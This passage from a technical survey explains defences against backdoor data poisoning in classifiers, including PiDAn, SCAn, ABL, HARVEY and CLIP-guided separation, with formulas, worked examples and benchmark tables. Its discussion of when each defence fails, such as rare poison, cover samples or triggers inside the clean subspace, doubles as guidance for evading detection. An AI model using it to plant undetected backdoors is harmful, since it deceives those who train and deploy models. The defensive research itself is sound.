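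For network traffic, the researchers used a gradient boosting model, a type of tree ensemble. The F1 scores here measure how well it detects malicious traffic without a trigger:

| Poisoned share of the training data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, discarding / patching | F1, discarding / patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 85.9% / 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% / 11.0% | 94.8% / 93.2% |
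| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% / 9.8% | 95.4% / 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0.0% / 9.3% | 87.1% / 92.6% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% / 11.0% | 96.5% / 95.3% |

The poisoning rate makes little difference to the defence. The dips in F1 probably occur because rare but harmless traffic also forms small clusters with a high error, and discarding these clusters removes genuine data.

The tests on program files used poisoning rates of up to 4%. At 4%, discarding clusters cut attack success from 98.7% to 6.2%, but at 2% attack success was still 21.0%. Patching at 2% was worse than no defence, raising attack success from 59.4% to 68.2%. Another variant discards clusters based on how sharply the model's error on them drops once they are added to the training data. It cut attack success at 2% to 6.4%.

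The defence would fail if the poisoned samples formed the largest cluster, since the procedure starts by treating that cluster as clean. Severi and colleagues also accept that an attacker could spread the trigger over both important and unimportant features. The poisoned samples would then be less likely to cluster in the chosen subspace, although the backdoor would probably work less often.

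## How is a projection estimated when clean and poisoned samples are mixed?

Severi and colleagues used a decision tree to choose a few input features in which poison should stand out. A defender working with a network's representations could instead look for the subspace in which the clean samples of a class lie. If the poisoned samples lie near a different subspace, as in the X-shaped example, each of them has a component outside the clean subspace. A defender who knew the clean subspace could measure that component, but the defender has only the class with clean and poisoned samples mixed together.

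PiDAn, which Wang, Li and colleagues built on the flatness measurements described earlier, estimates the clean subspace from the mixture and then examines whatever lies outside that estimate. The 2024 journal article *A Subspace Projective Clustering Approach for Backdoor Attack Detection* is probably the published version of the 2022 paper, because the two share an author and the second half of their titles, and "subspace projective clustering" fairly describes what PiDAn does.

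### If the clean subspace were known

Let the columns of a matrix P₁ be unit vectors, at right angles to one another, that span the clean subspace. Multiplying a representation by P₁P₁ᵀ projects it onto that subspace. Multiplying it by I − P₁P₁ᵀ gives the *residual*, which is the part that the projection discards. Now stack the representations of one class as the columns of a matrix X and give each sample i a weight aᵢ. PiDAn starts from an ideal problem:

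maximise aᵀXᵀ(I − P₁P₁ᵀ)Xa, subject to aᵀa = 1.

The expression is the squared length of the weighted sum of the residuals. The constraint fixes the total of the squared weights, because otherwise making every weight larger would increase the expression. A clean sample has a residual of zero, so giving it weight adds nothing to the sum and leaves less weight for other samples. The best solution therefore puts all the weight on poisoned samples.

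Because the residuals are summed before their length is measured, the problem favours groups of samples whose residuals point in the same direction. Suppose four samples have residuals of length 1. If all four residuals point the same way, weights of ½ give a sum of length 2, and the expression equals 4. If they are at right angles to one another, the expression equals 1 whatever the weights. Samples with the same trigger should have similar residuals, while those of unusual clean samples, such as a blurred photograph or a drawing of a bird, should point in various directions. Wang and colleagues call their approach *coherence optimisation*.

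Real clean samples don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. Wang and colleagues model each representation as a part specific to the object, which lies in a subspace, plus a part common to all objects, which they treat as noise at right angles to the first. This noise gives clean samples small residuals too. The method can tolerate these residuals as long as they don't line up in one direction more strongly than those of the poisoned samples.

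### Estimating the projection from the mixture

The defender doesn't know P₁, so PiDAn replaces it with a matrix P made from the first k principal directions of the mixed class. It uses the smallest k that keeps a set share of the variance, usually 95%. This assumes that poisoned samples vary less than the genuine samples of the target class, so these directions mostly describe the genuine ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that poisoned samples vary less because there are usually fewer of them and because an attacker wants them to be inconspicuous.

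P only needs to be closer to the clean subspace than to the poisoned one, according to *Backdoor Attack Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Li, 2022), a set of slides on the method by one of its inventors. Clean samples then have smaller residuals than poisoned ones, even if P doesn't match the clean subspace exactly and the clean residuals aren't zero.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the last-layer representations of every sample in a class. Centre them using clean test images, and scale them to length one.
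2. Compute the principal directions of the class and keep the first k as P.
3. Find the unit vector a that maximises aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa.
4. Test whether the entries of a form one group or two, and compare the result with those for the other classes.
5. In each class that fails the test, split the entries of a in two with k-means and treat the smaller cluster as poisoned.
6. Remove those samples and retrain. Alternatively, relabel them with their source class and continue training.

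Step 3 has an exact solution. Let yᵢ = (I − PPᵀ)xᵢ be the residual of sample i, and let Y be the matrix with these residuals as its columns. The best a is the eigenvector of YᵀY with the largest eigenvalue, λ. From YᵀYa = λa it follows that

aᵢ = (yᵢ · w) / √λ,

where w is the unit vector along Ya, which is also the direction in which the residuals are largest overall. Apart from the constant √λ, a sample's weight is therefore its position along the main direction of the residuals. This makes PiDAn a close relative of the method of Tran and colleagues, who score samples by their position along the main direction of the class. PiDAn removes the k strongest directions first.

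If P and the residuals come from data with the same centre, w is the (k + 1)th principal direction of the class, so the result seems sensitive to the choice of k. Suppose the poison stretches the class along a single direction. If that direction is among the first k, it is part of P and disappears from the residuals. If it comes after the (k + 1)th, w is a direction of ordinary variation instead. Therefore, w matches the poison's direction only when k is exactly one less than that direction's rank.

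In practice, the choice seems to matter much less. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of variance kept from 95% to 99% on a traffic-sign dataset, their measure of suspicion for the poisoned class stayed between 34.5 and 37.5, far above the alarm threshold of 3. Perhaps the poison affects many of the lower-variance directions. The centring may also help. Principal component analysis normally measures variance around the mean of the whole class, whereas PiDAn centres the samples on the clean mean, which differs from the class mean by εΔ in the notation used earlier. Centring on the clean mean adds ε²ΔΔᵀ to the spread of the samples, and any part of that outside P strengthens the direction in which the two groups differ.

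### An example in three dimensions

Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be unit vectors along three axes. Suppose ten clean samples lie at each of the points e₁, −e₁, e₂ and −e₂, so the clean subspace is the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂. Four poisoned samples lie at (0.6, 0, 0.8). The data are already centred on the clean mean, and k is 2.

With the true clean plane, each poisoned sample would have a residual of 0.8 and a weight of ½, and every clean sample would have zero for both. The defender has to use the mixture, for which

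XXᵀ = 
[21.44, 0, 1.92]
[0, 20, 0]
[1.92, 0, 2.56].

Its eigenvalues are 21.63, 20 and 2.37. The first two eigenvectors span a plane that is tilted about 6 degrees from the clean plane, towards the poison. The residuals lie along the third eigenvector, (−0.10, 0, 0.99), and are about 0.74 for poisoned samples and at most 0.10 for clean ones. The weights are 0.48 for poisoned samples and between −0.07 and 0.07 for clean ones, so k-means separates the two groups easily.

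Now keep one clean sample at each of the four points and add two poisoned samples at the same place as before. Poison now makes up a third of the class, and the estimated plane leans by almost 27 degrees:

| Samples | Poisoned share | Lean of the estimated plane | Residual of poisoned samples | Residual of clean samples at ±e₁ | Residual of clean samples at ±e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clean, 4 poisoned | 9% | 5.7° | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0 |
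| 4 clean, 2 poisoned | 33% | 26.6° | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0 |
| 4 clean, 10 poisoned | 71% | 47.4° | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0 |

In the second row, the poisoned samples and two of the clean ones have residuals of the same size. The sign of the weight separates one of those clean samples from the poisoned ones, but the other has the same weight as they do, 0.5, so no clustering method could tell them apart by weight. In the third row, the poisoned samples have pulled the plane so close to them that they lie almost in it, and the clean samples at e₁ and −e₁ look like the outliers.

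The poison must therefore be coherent enough to dominate the residuals but too weak for P to capture. The variance P keeps limits how large the poison's residuals can be. If every sample has length one after centring and P keeps at least 95% of the variance, the average squared residual over the class is at most 0.05. Poison that makes up a fraction ε of the class can then have an average squared residual of at most 0.05/ε. This limit falls as the poison fraction grows, so the root-mean-square residual can be at most about 0.71 at 10% poison and about 0.39 at one third.

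The 95% rule would fail in all three rows of the table. Two directions keep less than 95% of the variance in each row, so the rule would add the third, leaving no residuals. The first row falls just short, at 94.6%, and with three poisoned samples instead of four, the rule would choose k = 2 and find them. A real representation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so keeping 95% of the variance always leaves some residuals, but they may not contain the poison.

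### Do similar samples get similar weights?

For the last step to work, the poisoned samples must have weights close to one another. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any two samples,

|aᵢ − aⱼ| ≤ √(2(1 − ρᵢⱼ)/λ),

where ρᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ is the similarity of their representations, equal to 1 when they are identical. The proof is short. By the formula for the weights, two weights differ by at most the distance between the two residuals, divided by √λ. Projection never increases a distance, so the original representations are at least as far apart as the residuals. For vectors of length one, that original distance is √(2(1 − ρᵢⱼ)).

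Wang and colleagues found values of λ between 15 and 30 in their experiments and concluded that highly similar samples get almost equal weights. But the weights are small, because their squares must add up to 1. In a class with 400 poisoned samples, even the ideal solution gives each one a weight of only 0.05. With λ = 20, two of them would need a similarity above 0.993 for the bound to guarantee that their weights differ by less than 0.025. At a similarity of 0.9, the bound allows a difference of 0.1. Real weights may agree much more closely than this, but the bound would not account for it.

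The bound also doesn't guarantee a gap between the weights of poisoned and clean samples, because it only limits how much the weights of similar samples can differ. In the second row of the example, the poison and the clean sample at −e₁ have equal weights even though they are dissimilar (ρ = −0.6).

K-means would also have difficulty with the X-shaped example. Suppose most samples lie on the rising diagonal, and the poisoned ones lie on the falling diagonal on both sides of the crossing. With k = 1, the residuals of the poisoned samples point in opposite directions, so half of their weights are positive and half are negative, while the clean weights are near zero. K-means would then find about half of the poisoned samples at best. PiDAn is motivated by the fact that two groups can have the same mean but lie in different subspaces, yet its final step works properly only if the means of their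 residuals differ.

### One bell curve or two

K-means would split the weights of a clean class too, so PiDAn first decides which classes are poisoned. Tamang addresses the same problem in activation clustering by ignoring the smaller cluster if it contains more than 35% of the class. PiDAn instead fits two models to the weights, a single Gaussian and a mixture of two, and computes

J = −2 log(L₁/L₂),

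where L₁ and L₂ are the likelihoods of the weights under the one-Gaussian and two-Gaussian models. A large J means that two Gaussians fit much better than one. SCAn makes a similar comparison, but on the representations themselves and with the same covariance for both groups.

In measurements by Wang and colleagues, J clearly separates clean classes from poisoned ones, but not at the fixed threshold their theory implies. They say J follows a chi-squared distribution. Because the two-Gaussian model has three more parameters than the one-Gaussian model, a clean class should then exceed 16.3 only once in a thousand cases. They trained 13 networks to distinguish just two classes, one of them poisoned, and J ranged from 26 to 119 for the clean classes and from 360 to 1,104 for the poisoned ones. A threshold of 16.3 would therefore have flagged every clean class.

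PiDAn avoids this problem by comparing each class with the others. Its *anomaly index* is

Ĵ = |J − median(J)| / (1.1926 × APD(J)),

where the median is over all classes and APD is a measure of spread based on the differences between pairs of classes. Like the spread measure in SCAn, it is little affected by a few extreme values. PiDAn flags a class if J is above the median and the index exceeds a threshold of 2, 2.5 or 3. This comparison needs a reasonable number of clean classes. It can't work for a network with two classes, because both are equally far from their median, and a defender in that position has to judge the two values of J directly.

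Wang and colleagues associate a threshold of 3 with 99.9% confidence, which suggests about one false alarm per thousand clean classes. PiDAn flagged between 1.6% and 5.5% of clean classes, depending on the dataset and attack.

### Tests on photographs and traffic signs

Wang and colleagues tested PiDAn on 20 classes from ImageNet and all 43 classes of GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. For ImageNet, they used AlexNet, an older image network, with 800 genuine images per class. They chose ten random pairs of source and target classes and added 400 poisoned images to each target class. For GTSRB, they used a small convolutional network and three pairs, such as stop signs classified as speed-limit signs, with 800 poisoned images per pair.

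The attacks were TaCT, the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, and ordinary poisoning with mislabelled samples and a visible square as the trigger. Their success rates ranged from 78.2% to 96.5%, and clean accuracy was within one percentage point of an unpoisoned network's in every case.

The table below gives the share of poisoned classes that each method detected, followed by the share of clean classes that it flagged. Activation clustering flags a class if its silhouette score exceeds 0.10, and PiDAn uses a threshold of 3:

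| Dataset and attack | Activation clustering | SCAn | PiDAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, hidden trigger | 50.0% / 39.5% | 83.0% / 6.8% | 88.0% / 2.1% |
| ImageNet, TaCT | 50.0% / 38.4% | 96.0% / 5.3% | 98.0% / 2.1% |
| ImageNet, visible square | 51.0% / 38.4% | 100% / 4.2% | 100% / 1.6% |
| Traffic signs, hidden trigger | 76.6% / 60.2% | 96.7% / 5.9% | 96.7% / 5.2% |
| Traffic signs, TaCT | 100% / 62.4% | 96.7% / 4.8% | 96.7% / 5.5% |
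| Traffic signs, visible square | 100% / 59.5% | 100% / 5.2% | 100% / 4.0% |

Activation clustering did badly because clean and poisoned classes had silhouette scores in the same range, from 0.08 to 0.14. Raising its threshold to 0.15 reduced false alarms but left almost every poisoned class undetected. PiDAn was slightly better than SCAn on ImageNet and about equal on traffic signs. With a threshold of 2.5, PiDAn flagged more clean classes than SCAn in all six tests.

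SCAn's false-alarm rates are also much higher here than in the tests by Tang and colleagues, where it flagged almost no clean traffic-sign classes. The networks, poisoning rates and thresholds differed, so the table may understate how well SCAn can perform.

The methods differ much more in how well they pick out individual samples. Here the first figure in each cell is the share of poisoned samples that the method identified within the poisoned classes, and the second is the share of genuine samples that it wrongly identified as poisoned:

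| Dataset and attack | Activation clustering | SCAn | PiDAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, hidden trigger | 74.6% / 10.1% | 64.8% / 33.4% | 95.8% / 4.4% |
| ImageNet, TaCT | 74.9% / 11.5% | 65.1% / 34.5% | 95.2% / 3.0% |
| ImageNet, visible square | 80.3% / 7.4% | 65.8% / 32.6% | 96.5% / 3.0% |
| Traffic signs, hidden trigger | 82.4% / 12.6% | 33.1% / 51.5% | 97.7% / 12.0% |
| Traffic signs, TaCT | 82.9% / 16.5% | 33.4% / 52.2% | 97.5% / 13.4% |
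| Traffic signs, visible square | 71.4% / 14.0% | 35.0% / 52.1% | 98.5% / 11.9% |

PiDAn found at least 95% of the poison in every test. SCAn flagged a larger share of the genuine traffic signs than of the poisoned ones. Choosing the wrong group would not fully explain these errors, because flagging the other group would have found 67% of the hidden-trigger poison but also discarded 48% of the genuine images. SCAn can evidently detect that a class contains two groups without sorting the samples correctly.

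Wang and colleagues state in their conclusion that fewer than 10% of genuine samples are wrongly flagged. This is true for ImageNet, but the share was 11.9% to 13.4% for traffic signs. These figures also exclude the clean classes that PiDAn flags by mistake. At a 5% false-alarm rate, PiDAn would flag about two of the 42 clean traffic-sign classes in each run, and k-means would then remove the smaller cluster from each, which could be nearly half of the class's samples.

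After removing the flagged samples, Wang and colleagues retrained the networks. They did the same with the plain spectral method. The figures below are averages over ten pairs for ImageNet and three for traffic signs:

| Test images | Error before defence | Error after PiDAn | Error after the plain spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 7.4% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet, with trigger | 82.5% | 4.9% | 76.6% |
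| Traffic signs, ordinary | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Traffic signs, with trigger | 88.4% | 8.7% | 82.1% |

PiDAn removed most of the backdoor's effect and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. Its highest errors on triggered images were 12.3% for one ImageNet pair and 13.2% for 30 km/h signs, whose target was the similar-looking 80 km/h sign.

The comparison with the spectral method is unfair, though, because Wang and colleagues let it remove only 15% of the samples in the target class. For ImageNet that is 180 of 1,200, so even with a perfect ranking it could have removed at most 45% of the 400 poisoned images. The usual setting, which removes 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples, would have removed 600.

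The ranking's accuracy varied from pair to pair. On average, 101 of the 180 images removed were poisoned, whereas a random choice would have caught 60. For the best pair, the method removed 174 poisoned images and six clean ones, but for the worst it removed no poisoned images. Some of the high errors after retraining therefore came from the limit on removals, and others from failure to find the direction that reveals the poison.

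PiDAn computed its weights in 124 seconds on ImageNet and 6 seconds on the traffic signs, while SCAn took 11.2 hours and 550 seconds. PiDAn also detected the target class when the poison came from several source classes, up to 10 for ImageNet and 42 for traffic signs. On the traffic signs, triggers of different sizes and in different positions gave anomaly indices between 10 and 18, and a watermark and a noise pattern covering the whole image also gave indices above the threshold. Wang and colleagues tried an attack that trains the network to merge the two groups, and the index stayed above 3.

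### How much poison does the method need?

The ImageNet tests used 400 poisoned images for every 800 genuine ones, so a third of the target class was poisoned. Many of the attacks described earlier poisoned a far smaller share. When Wang and colleagues lowered the ratio of poisoned to genuine images to 5%, or 40 to 800, the anomaly index fell to about 2, so PiDAn would miss the class at the threshold of 3 used in the main tests. Above a ratio of 10%, the index exceeded the threshold for every attack they tried.

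The PiDAn paper argues that its method's failure at a 5% poisoning ratio matters less than it seems, because the attacks also became weaker, with success rates falling to 65% on ImageNet and 80% on traffic signs. But a trigger that works 80% of the time on a stop sign is still dangerous. The single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded even more often at the same ratio, and SPECTRE removed nearly all of the poisoned samples. These results show that a 5% ratio can be enough for a strong backdoor, but they don't establish that SPECTRE would have worked where PiDAn failed, because the experiments used different networks and datasets.

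The formula for the residuals helps explain the failure. As the poison gets rarer, fewer residuals point along its direction, so their combined effect shrinks until ordinary variation determines w. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch some of these attacks, but at that threshold PiDAn flagged 9.8% to 13.2% of clean classes.

PiDAn also needs some clean data, because it centres each class using clean test images. With TaCT on ImageNet, the detection rate was 65% when the number of clean images was 0.2% of the number of genuine training images in the class, 82% at 1% and 98% at 10%. For a class with 800 genuine training images, 1% is 8 clean images and 10% is 80. Wang and colleagues describe the performance as stable above 1%, but the detection rate rose by 16 percentage points between 1% and 10%. On traffic signs, it was already 93.3% at 1%.

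An error in the centre shifts every sample in the class by the same amount. If part of that shift lies outside P, it appears in all the residuals. PiDAn is designed to detect what residuals have in common, so the error can become the main direction even though it is unrelated to the trigger.

The last step treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, which is wrong when most of the class is poisoned. By then the poison may also have entered P, as in the third row of the example. Instead of relying on cluster size, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, add the features of a representative example from a cluster to those of benign samples and check whether the network misclassifies the result. If the cluster contains triggered images, its features should cause misclassification whichever benign samples they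 are added to. PiDAn could replace its last rule with such a test, but the test wouldn't help if the weights had failed to separate the groups.

### Keeping the poison out of the estimate

SPECTRE discards suspicious samples while it estimates the clean covariance. PiDAn has no such step, so every poisoned sample affects P. A defender with clean samples from each class can instead use them to define what is normal, as Yang and colleagues do in *SCR*. They reconstruct each suspect representation as a weighted average of 30 clean ones from the same class. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and SCR chooses them separately for each sample to bring the average as close as possible to the suspect representation. The residual is the suspect representation minus this average.

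In the three-dimensional example, suppose the defender knows one clean sample at each of the four points. The closest weighted average of these samples to (0.6, 0, 0.8) is (0.6, 0, 0), apart from a small adjustment that SCR makes to keep the weights even. The poisoned residual is then 0.8 however many poisoned samples the attacker adds, because none of them is used in the reconstruction.

Clean references create a different problem because they may omit some kinds of genuine image. If 30 reference photographs of birds include none of a bird in flight, a genuine photograph of one may have a large residual. Yang and colleagues' method, SCR, therefore looks for a direction that many residuals in a class share, as PiDAn does, rather than treating a large residual as proof of poison. It also compares the strength of that shift across classes. On each of three datasets, SCR found more than 99.5%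 of the poisoned samples and flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones, averaged over the attacks. Genuine photographs of a kind missing from the references could still produce a shared shift, especially if they resembled one another.

The same idea can work for a defender who has a finished network but no training data. Detectors for this setting often search for an input that makes the network favour a given class as strongly as possible, and report a backdoor if one class scores much higher than the others. A class with very distinctive natural features can score as high as the backdoor's target class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) therefore use a small clean set to identify each class's own features and steer the search away from them (*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*).

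They justify this with a simple classifier that scores an input y for class k as wₖ · y. For a clean class, they assume that wₖ is a weighted sum of that class's clean training samples, so any input orthogonal to all of those samples scores zero. For the target class, wₖ also contains a multiple of a triggered sample. If part of that sample lies outside the span of the clean ones, an input pointing along that part still scores above zero, so restricting the search to orthogonal inputs leaves only the target class with a positive score. For deep networks, they replace the orthogonality requirement with a penalty on inputs whose internal features resemble those of the class.

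Estimating the subspace from clean samples prevents the poison from tilting it, but can't reveal a trigger that acts within the clean subspace. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) makes this limit explicit for a different kind of system, learned controllers in mobile phone networks. Its defence checks each observation s that a controller receives using the residual (I − UUᵀ)(s − μ), where U spans an estimated "safe" subspace and μ is the estimated mean. If the trigger lies entirely outside the subspace, projecting the observation onto the subspace removes the trigger completely, and the controller behaves normally again. As more of the trigger falls inside, the projection removes less of it. A trigger that lies entirely inside leaves no residual, however accurately the defender has estimated the subspace.

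## Can the course of training, or a few clean samples, reveal the poison?

Most of the methods so far examine a network after training. But a trigger also affects training itself, because a rule such as "a grey pixel means bird" is much simpler than any description of birds. If a network learns the simple rule first, a defender can look for samples that it learns unusually early.

A sample's *loss* is ℓ = −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the sample's given label. Training lowers the average loss, and a loss near zero means that the network is almost certain of the label. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss over epochs (passes through the data). The loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones for all nine attacks. For six of them, the loss on poisoned samples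 was almost zero after two epochs.

Deleting the samples with a low loss early in training isn't enough. The loss curves show averages, and some poisoned samples keep a high loss. These can be enough to plant the backdoor, because the strongest attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the defender waits longer, many clean samples also reach a low loss. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore widens the loss gap between poisoned and clean samples, isolates a small portion of the poisoned ones, and uses them to undo the backdoor.

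### Isolating a few samples and unlearning them

In the first phase, which lasts 20 epochs, ABL minimises the average of

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5.

Training is ordinary while a sample's loss is above 0.5. If the loss falls below 0.5, which means the network gives the label a probability of more than about 61%, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps the loss on clean samples near the threshold. Li and colleagues argue that the loss on poisoned samples falls too fast for the same rule to hold it there.

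The defender then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a small patch, all 500 were poisoned. Without the threshold, only 26% were poisoned, and the rest were clean images that were easy to learn.

This leaves 4,500 poisoned images in the training data and a network that has already learned the backdoor. The defender trains the network normally for another 60 epochs to improve its accuracy, then spends 20 epochs minimising

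(average loss on the remaining samples) − (average loss on the isolated samples).

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated samples, a technique called gradient ascent. All the poisoned images link the same trigger to the same class, so breaking that link for 500 of them also weakens it for the others. In the patch attack, gradient ascent reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 3.0%, while deleting the 500 images and retraining from scratch left it at 100%.

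Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. The worst result was 29.8%, for an attack that builds its triggers from features of ordinary images. The resulting networks had an average clean accuracy of 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained on unpoisoned images, although the paper's abstract describes them as performing as well as networks trained on clean data. Even with half the dataset poisoned, ABL reduced attack success from 100% to between 5% and 27% in four attacks.

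### Learning the backdoor on purpose

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, train a separate network to recognise poison. Their method, HARVEY, replaces the usual loss with

C(1 − p),

where C is a constant. The usual loss has no upper limit, so the best place to split the samples varies from attack to attack. This one always lies between 0 and C, which lets the defender split them near the middle.

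1. Train a network on the full dataset for 20 epochs. Treat the half of the samples with the lowest loss as suspect and the other half as clean.
2. Start a new reference network and train it for 20 rounds. In each round, train it on the suspect samples for ten epochs, then use gradient ascent for one epoch on the samples currently judged clean. Score the whole dataset, split it again, and pass the half of the suspects with the lowest loss to the next round.
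3. Check the final suspects with the reference network from the first round, and return those with a high loss to the clean set.
4. Train the final network on the clean set in the normal way.

Step 3 is needed because the reference network becomes too specialised. By the last round, it gives a low loss to most genuine images of the target class as well as to the poisoned images, whereas the first-round network can still distinguish the two.

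Zhao and Wressnegger argue that training a reference network on the backdoor is easier than training one on the clean task. A network that learns the clean task has to distinguish every class, and difficult clean images can end up with the same loss as poisoned ones. The backdoor is only a single rule to learn, and the samples with the lowest loss are mostly poisoned from the start, so each round can begin with a purer set of poisoned samples than the last.

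Their comparison with DBD, an earlier defence, supports this. DBD first learns from the images without their labels, then treats the half of the dataset whose labels fit worst as suspect. It keeps those images for the final training but ignores their labels. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, DBD caught an average of 60% of the poison across six attacks, while HARVEY caught 99.7%. DBD took 19 hours, compared with just under one hour for HARVEY and half an hour for ordinary training.

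Most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY reduced attack success to less than 2% in every case, and the ResNet's average clean accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a defence. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success never exceeded 0.5%. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested ABL, choosing the best threshold for each attack. With ABL, a warping attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 55.8% of the time, and a blended pattern on Tiny ImageNet succeeded almost 100% of the time.

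HARVEY discards many clean images along with the poison. In the patch attack on CIFAR-10, it removed all 5,000 poisoned images but also about 4,000 clean ones, so only 56% of the images it removed were poisoned. Losing the clean images lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 93.8%.

Clean samples that are easy to learn could mislead a method that looks for low loss. To test this, Zhao and Wressnegger replaced part of the dataset with copies of a single clean image, which a network can learn as quickly as a trigger. HARVEY still kept attack success below 3%, but clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the network had fewer different images to learn from.

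### Poison that the network learns slowly

Cover samples can reverse the order of learning, because their correct labels train the network to ignore the trigger. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested this using Adaptive-Blend, an attack by Qi and colleagues that combines cover samples with a trigger that differs between training and use. After ten epochs, poisoned samples tended to have a higher loss than clean ones. In attacks without cover samples, poisoned samples had a lower loss, but the difference shrank when there were few poisoned samples.

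Guo and colleagues then measured how much of the poison each method found on CIFAR-10. The last three columns show the two parts of their own defence, separately and together:

| Attack | Poisoned share of the dataset | ABL | Prototype check | Distance weights | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 95% | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Patch | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 5% | 0% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
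| Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 0% | 95% | 7% | 86% |
| High-frequency pattern, clean labels | 5% | 93% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
| High-frequency pattern, clean labels | 0.3% | 1% | 0% | 97% | 93% |

ABL isolated 5% of the dataset in these tests, so choosing samples at random would have found about 5% of the poison. ABL found less than that in four of the six rows. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, the attacks still succeeded 99%, 51% and 70% of the time without a defence. In ABL's original tests, with 1% poisoned, it reduced attack success to at most 13.4% in six attacks, so its performance seems to deteriorate sharply somewhere between 1% and 0.3%.

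HARVEY may have the same weakness. If the poison has a higher loss than the clean samples after the first 20 epochs, most of it will end up in the half judged clean, and the reference network will unlearn the backdoor instead of learning it. Zhao and Wressnegger didn't test HARVEY against Adaptive-Blend.

The defence of Guo and colleagues uses ten clean samples per class, or 100 in total for CIFAR-10. It first trains a network on these samples alone and averages the representations of each class to get a *prototype*. It then continues training only on samples whose nearest prototype matches their label. This works against Adaptive-Blend because the cover samples delay the backdoor. Until the network learns the backdoor, it places a triggered aeroplane near the other aeroplanes, so the nearest prototype does not match the label "bird". Without cover samples, the network learns the trigger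 too soon for the defence to work.

The other part of the defence therefore gives each sample a weight based on its distance from the clean samples in representation space. Distant samples get a negative weight, which makes the network unlearn them. Together, the two parts flagged at most 3% of the clean samples and reduced attack success to below 2% in all six cases.

### Using CLIP as the reference

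A defender without verified samples may still have a model from a trusted source. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions. Given a list of class names, CLIP can classify images without further training, and it was not trained on the suspect dataset's labels.

1. Train a network on the suspect data. Record each sample's loss after five epochs.
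2. Calculate the loss that CLIP gives each sample's label. A high loss suggests that the label is wrong.
3. Treat a sample as poisoned if its CLIP loss is in the highest 10% or its loss in the suspect network is in the lowest 10%.
4. Treat a sample as clean if its CLIP loss is outside the highest 20% and its loss in the suspect network is outside the lowest 20%. Set the remaining samples aside.
5. Fine-tune the suspect network to fit the clean set and unlearn the labels of the poisoned set, while bringing its predictions on the poisoned set closer to CLIP's.

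The two losses catch different kinds of poison. CLIP can detect a mislabelled aeroplane even if the network learns the trigger slowly. It helps little with clean-label poison, whose labels are correct, so for those samples the method relies on the network learning the trigger early.

Xu and colleagues tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned in the mislabelled attacks. Their defence reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%, and average clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. In the same tests, ABL left attack success at 43.7%. The defence took less than three minutes once the suspect network was trained. Against clean-label attacks on traffic signs, it reduced clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.7%.

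Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the split in step 3. Let A mean that a sample's CLIP loss is in the highest fraction σ of the whole population, and B that its loss in the suspect network is in the lowest fraction σ. The theorem assumes that

- a mislabelled poisoned sample satisfies A with a probability of at least 1 − α_L;
- a clean-label poisoned sample satisfies B with a probability of at least 1 − α_CL;
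- a clean sample satisfies A with a probability of at most β_A, and B with a probability of at most β_B;
- the samples within each of these three groups are independent of one another;
- both ways of scoring, the percentile ranks and the thresholds were fixed independently of the samples being judged.

Suppose there are n_L mislabelled, n_CL clean-label and n_C clean samples. Then, for any t > 0,

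P(share of mislabelled poison found < 1 − α_L − t) ≤ exp(−2n_L t²),

P(share of clean-label poison found < 1 − α_CL − t) ≤ exp(−2n_CL t²),

P(false positive rate > β_A + β_B + t) ≤ exp(−2n_C t²).

With 2,500 mislabelled samples, for example, there is at most a 1.1% chance that the share found is more than three percentage points below 1 − α_L.

The theorem assumes that the scores separate poison from clean data, which is the main thing a defender wants to establish. It shows only that the results on a finite dataset will be close to what that separation implies. The defender doesn't know the error rates, including α_L, and the choice of σ limits how small they can be. If 20% of the data is mislabelled poison and σ is 10%, at most half of that poison can satisfy A.

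The theorem also doesn't cover the method as Xu and colleagues run it, because they train the suspect network on the same samples that it scores. It gives no guarantee about attack success or clean accuracy after fine-tuning.

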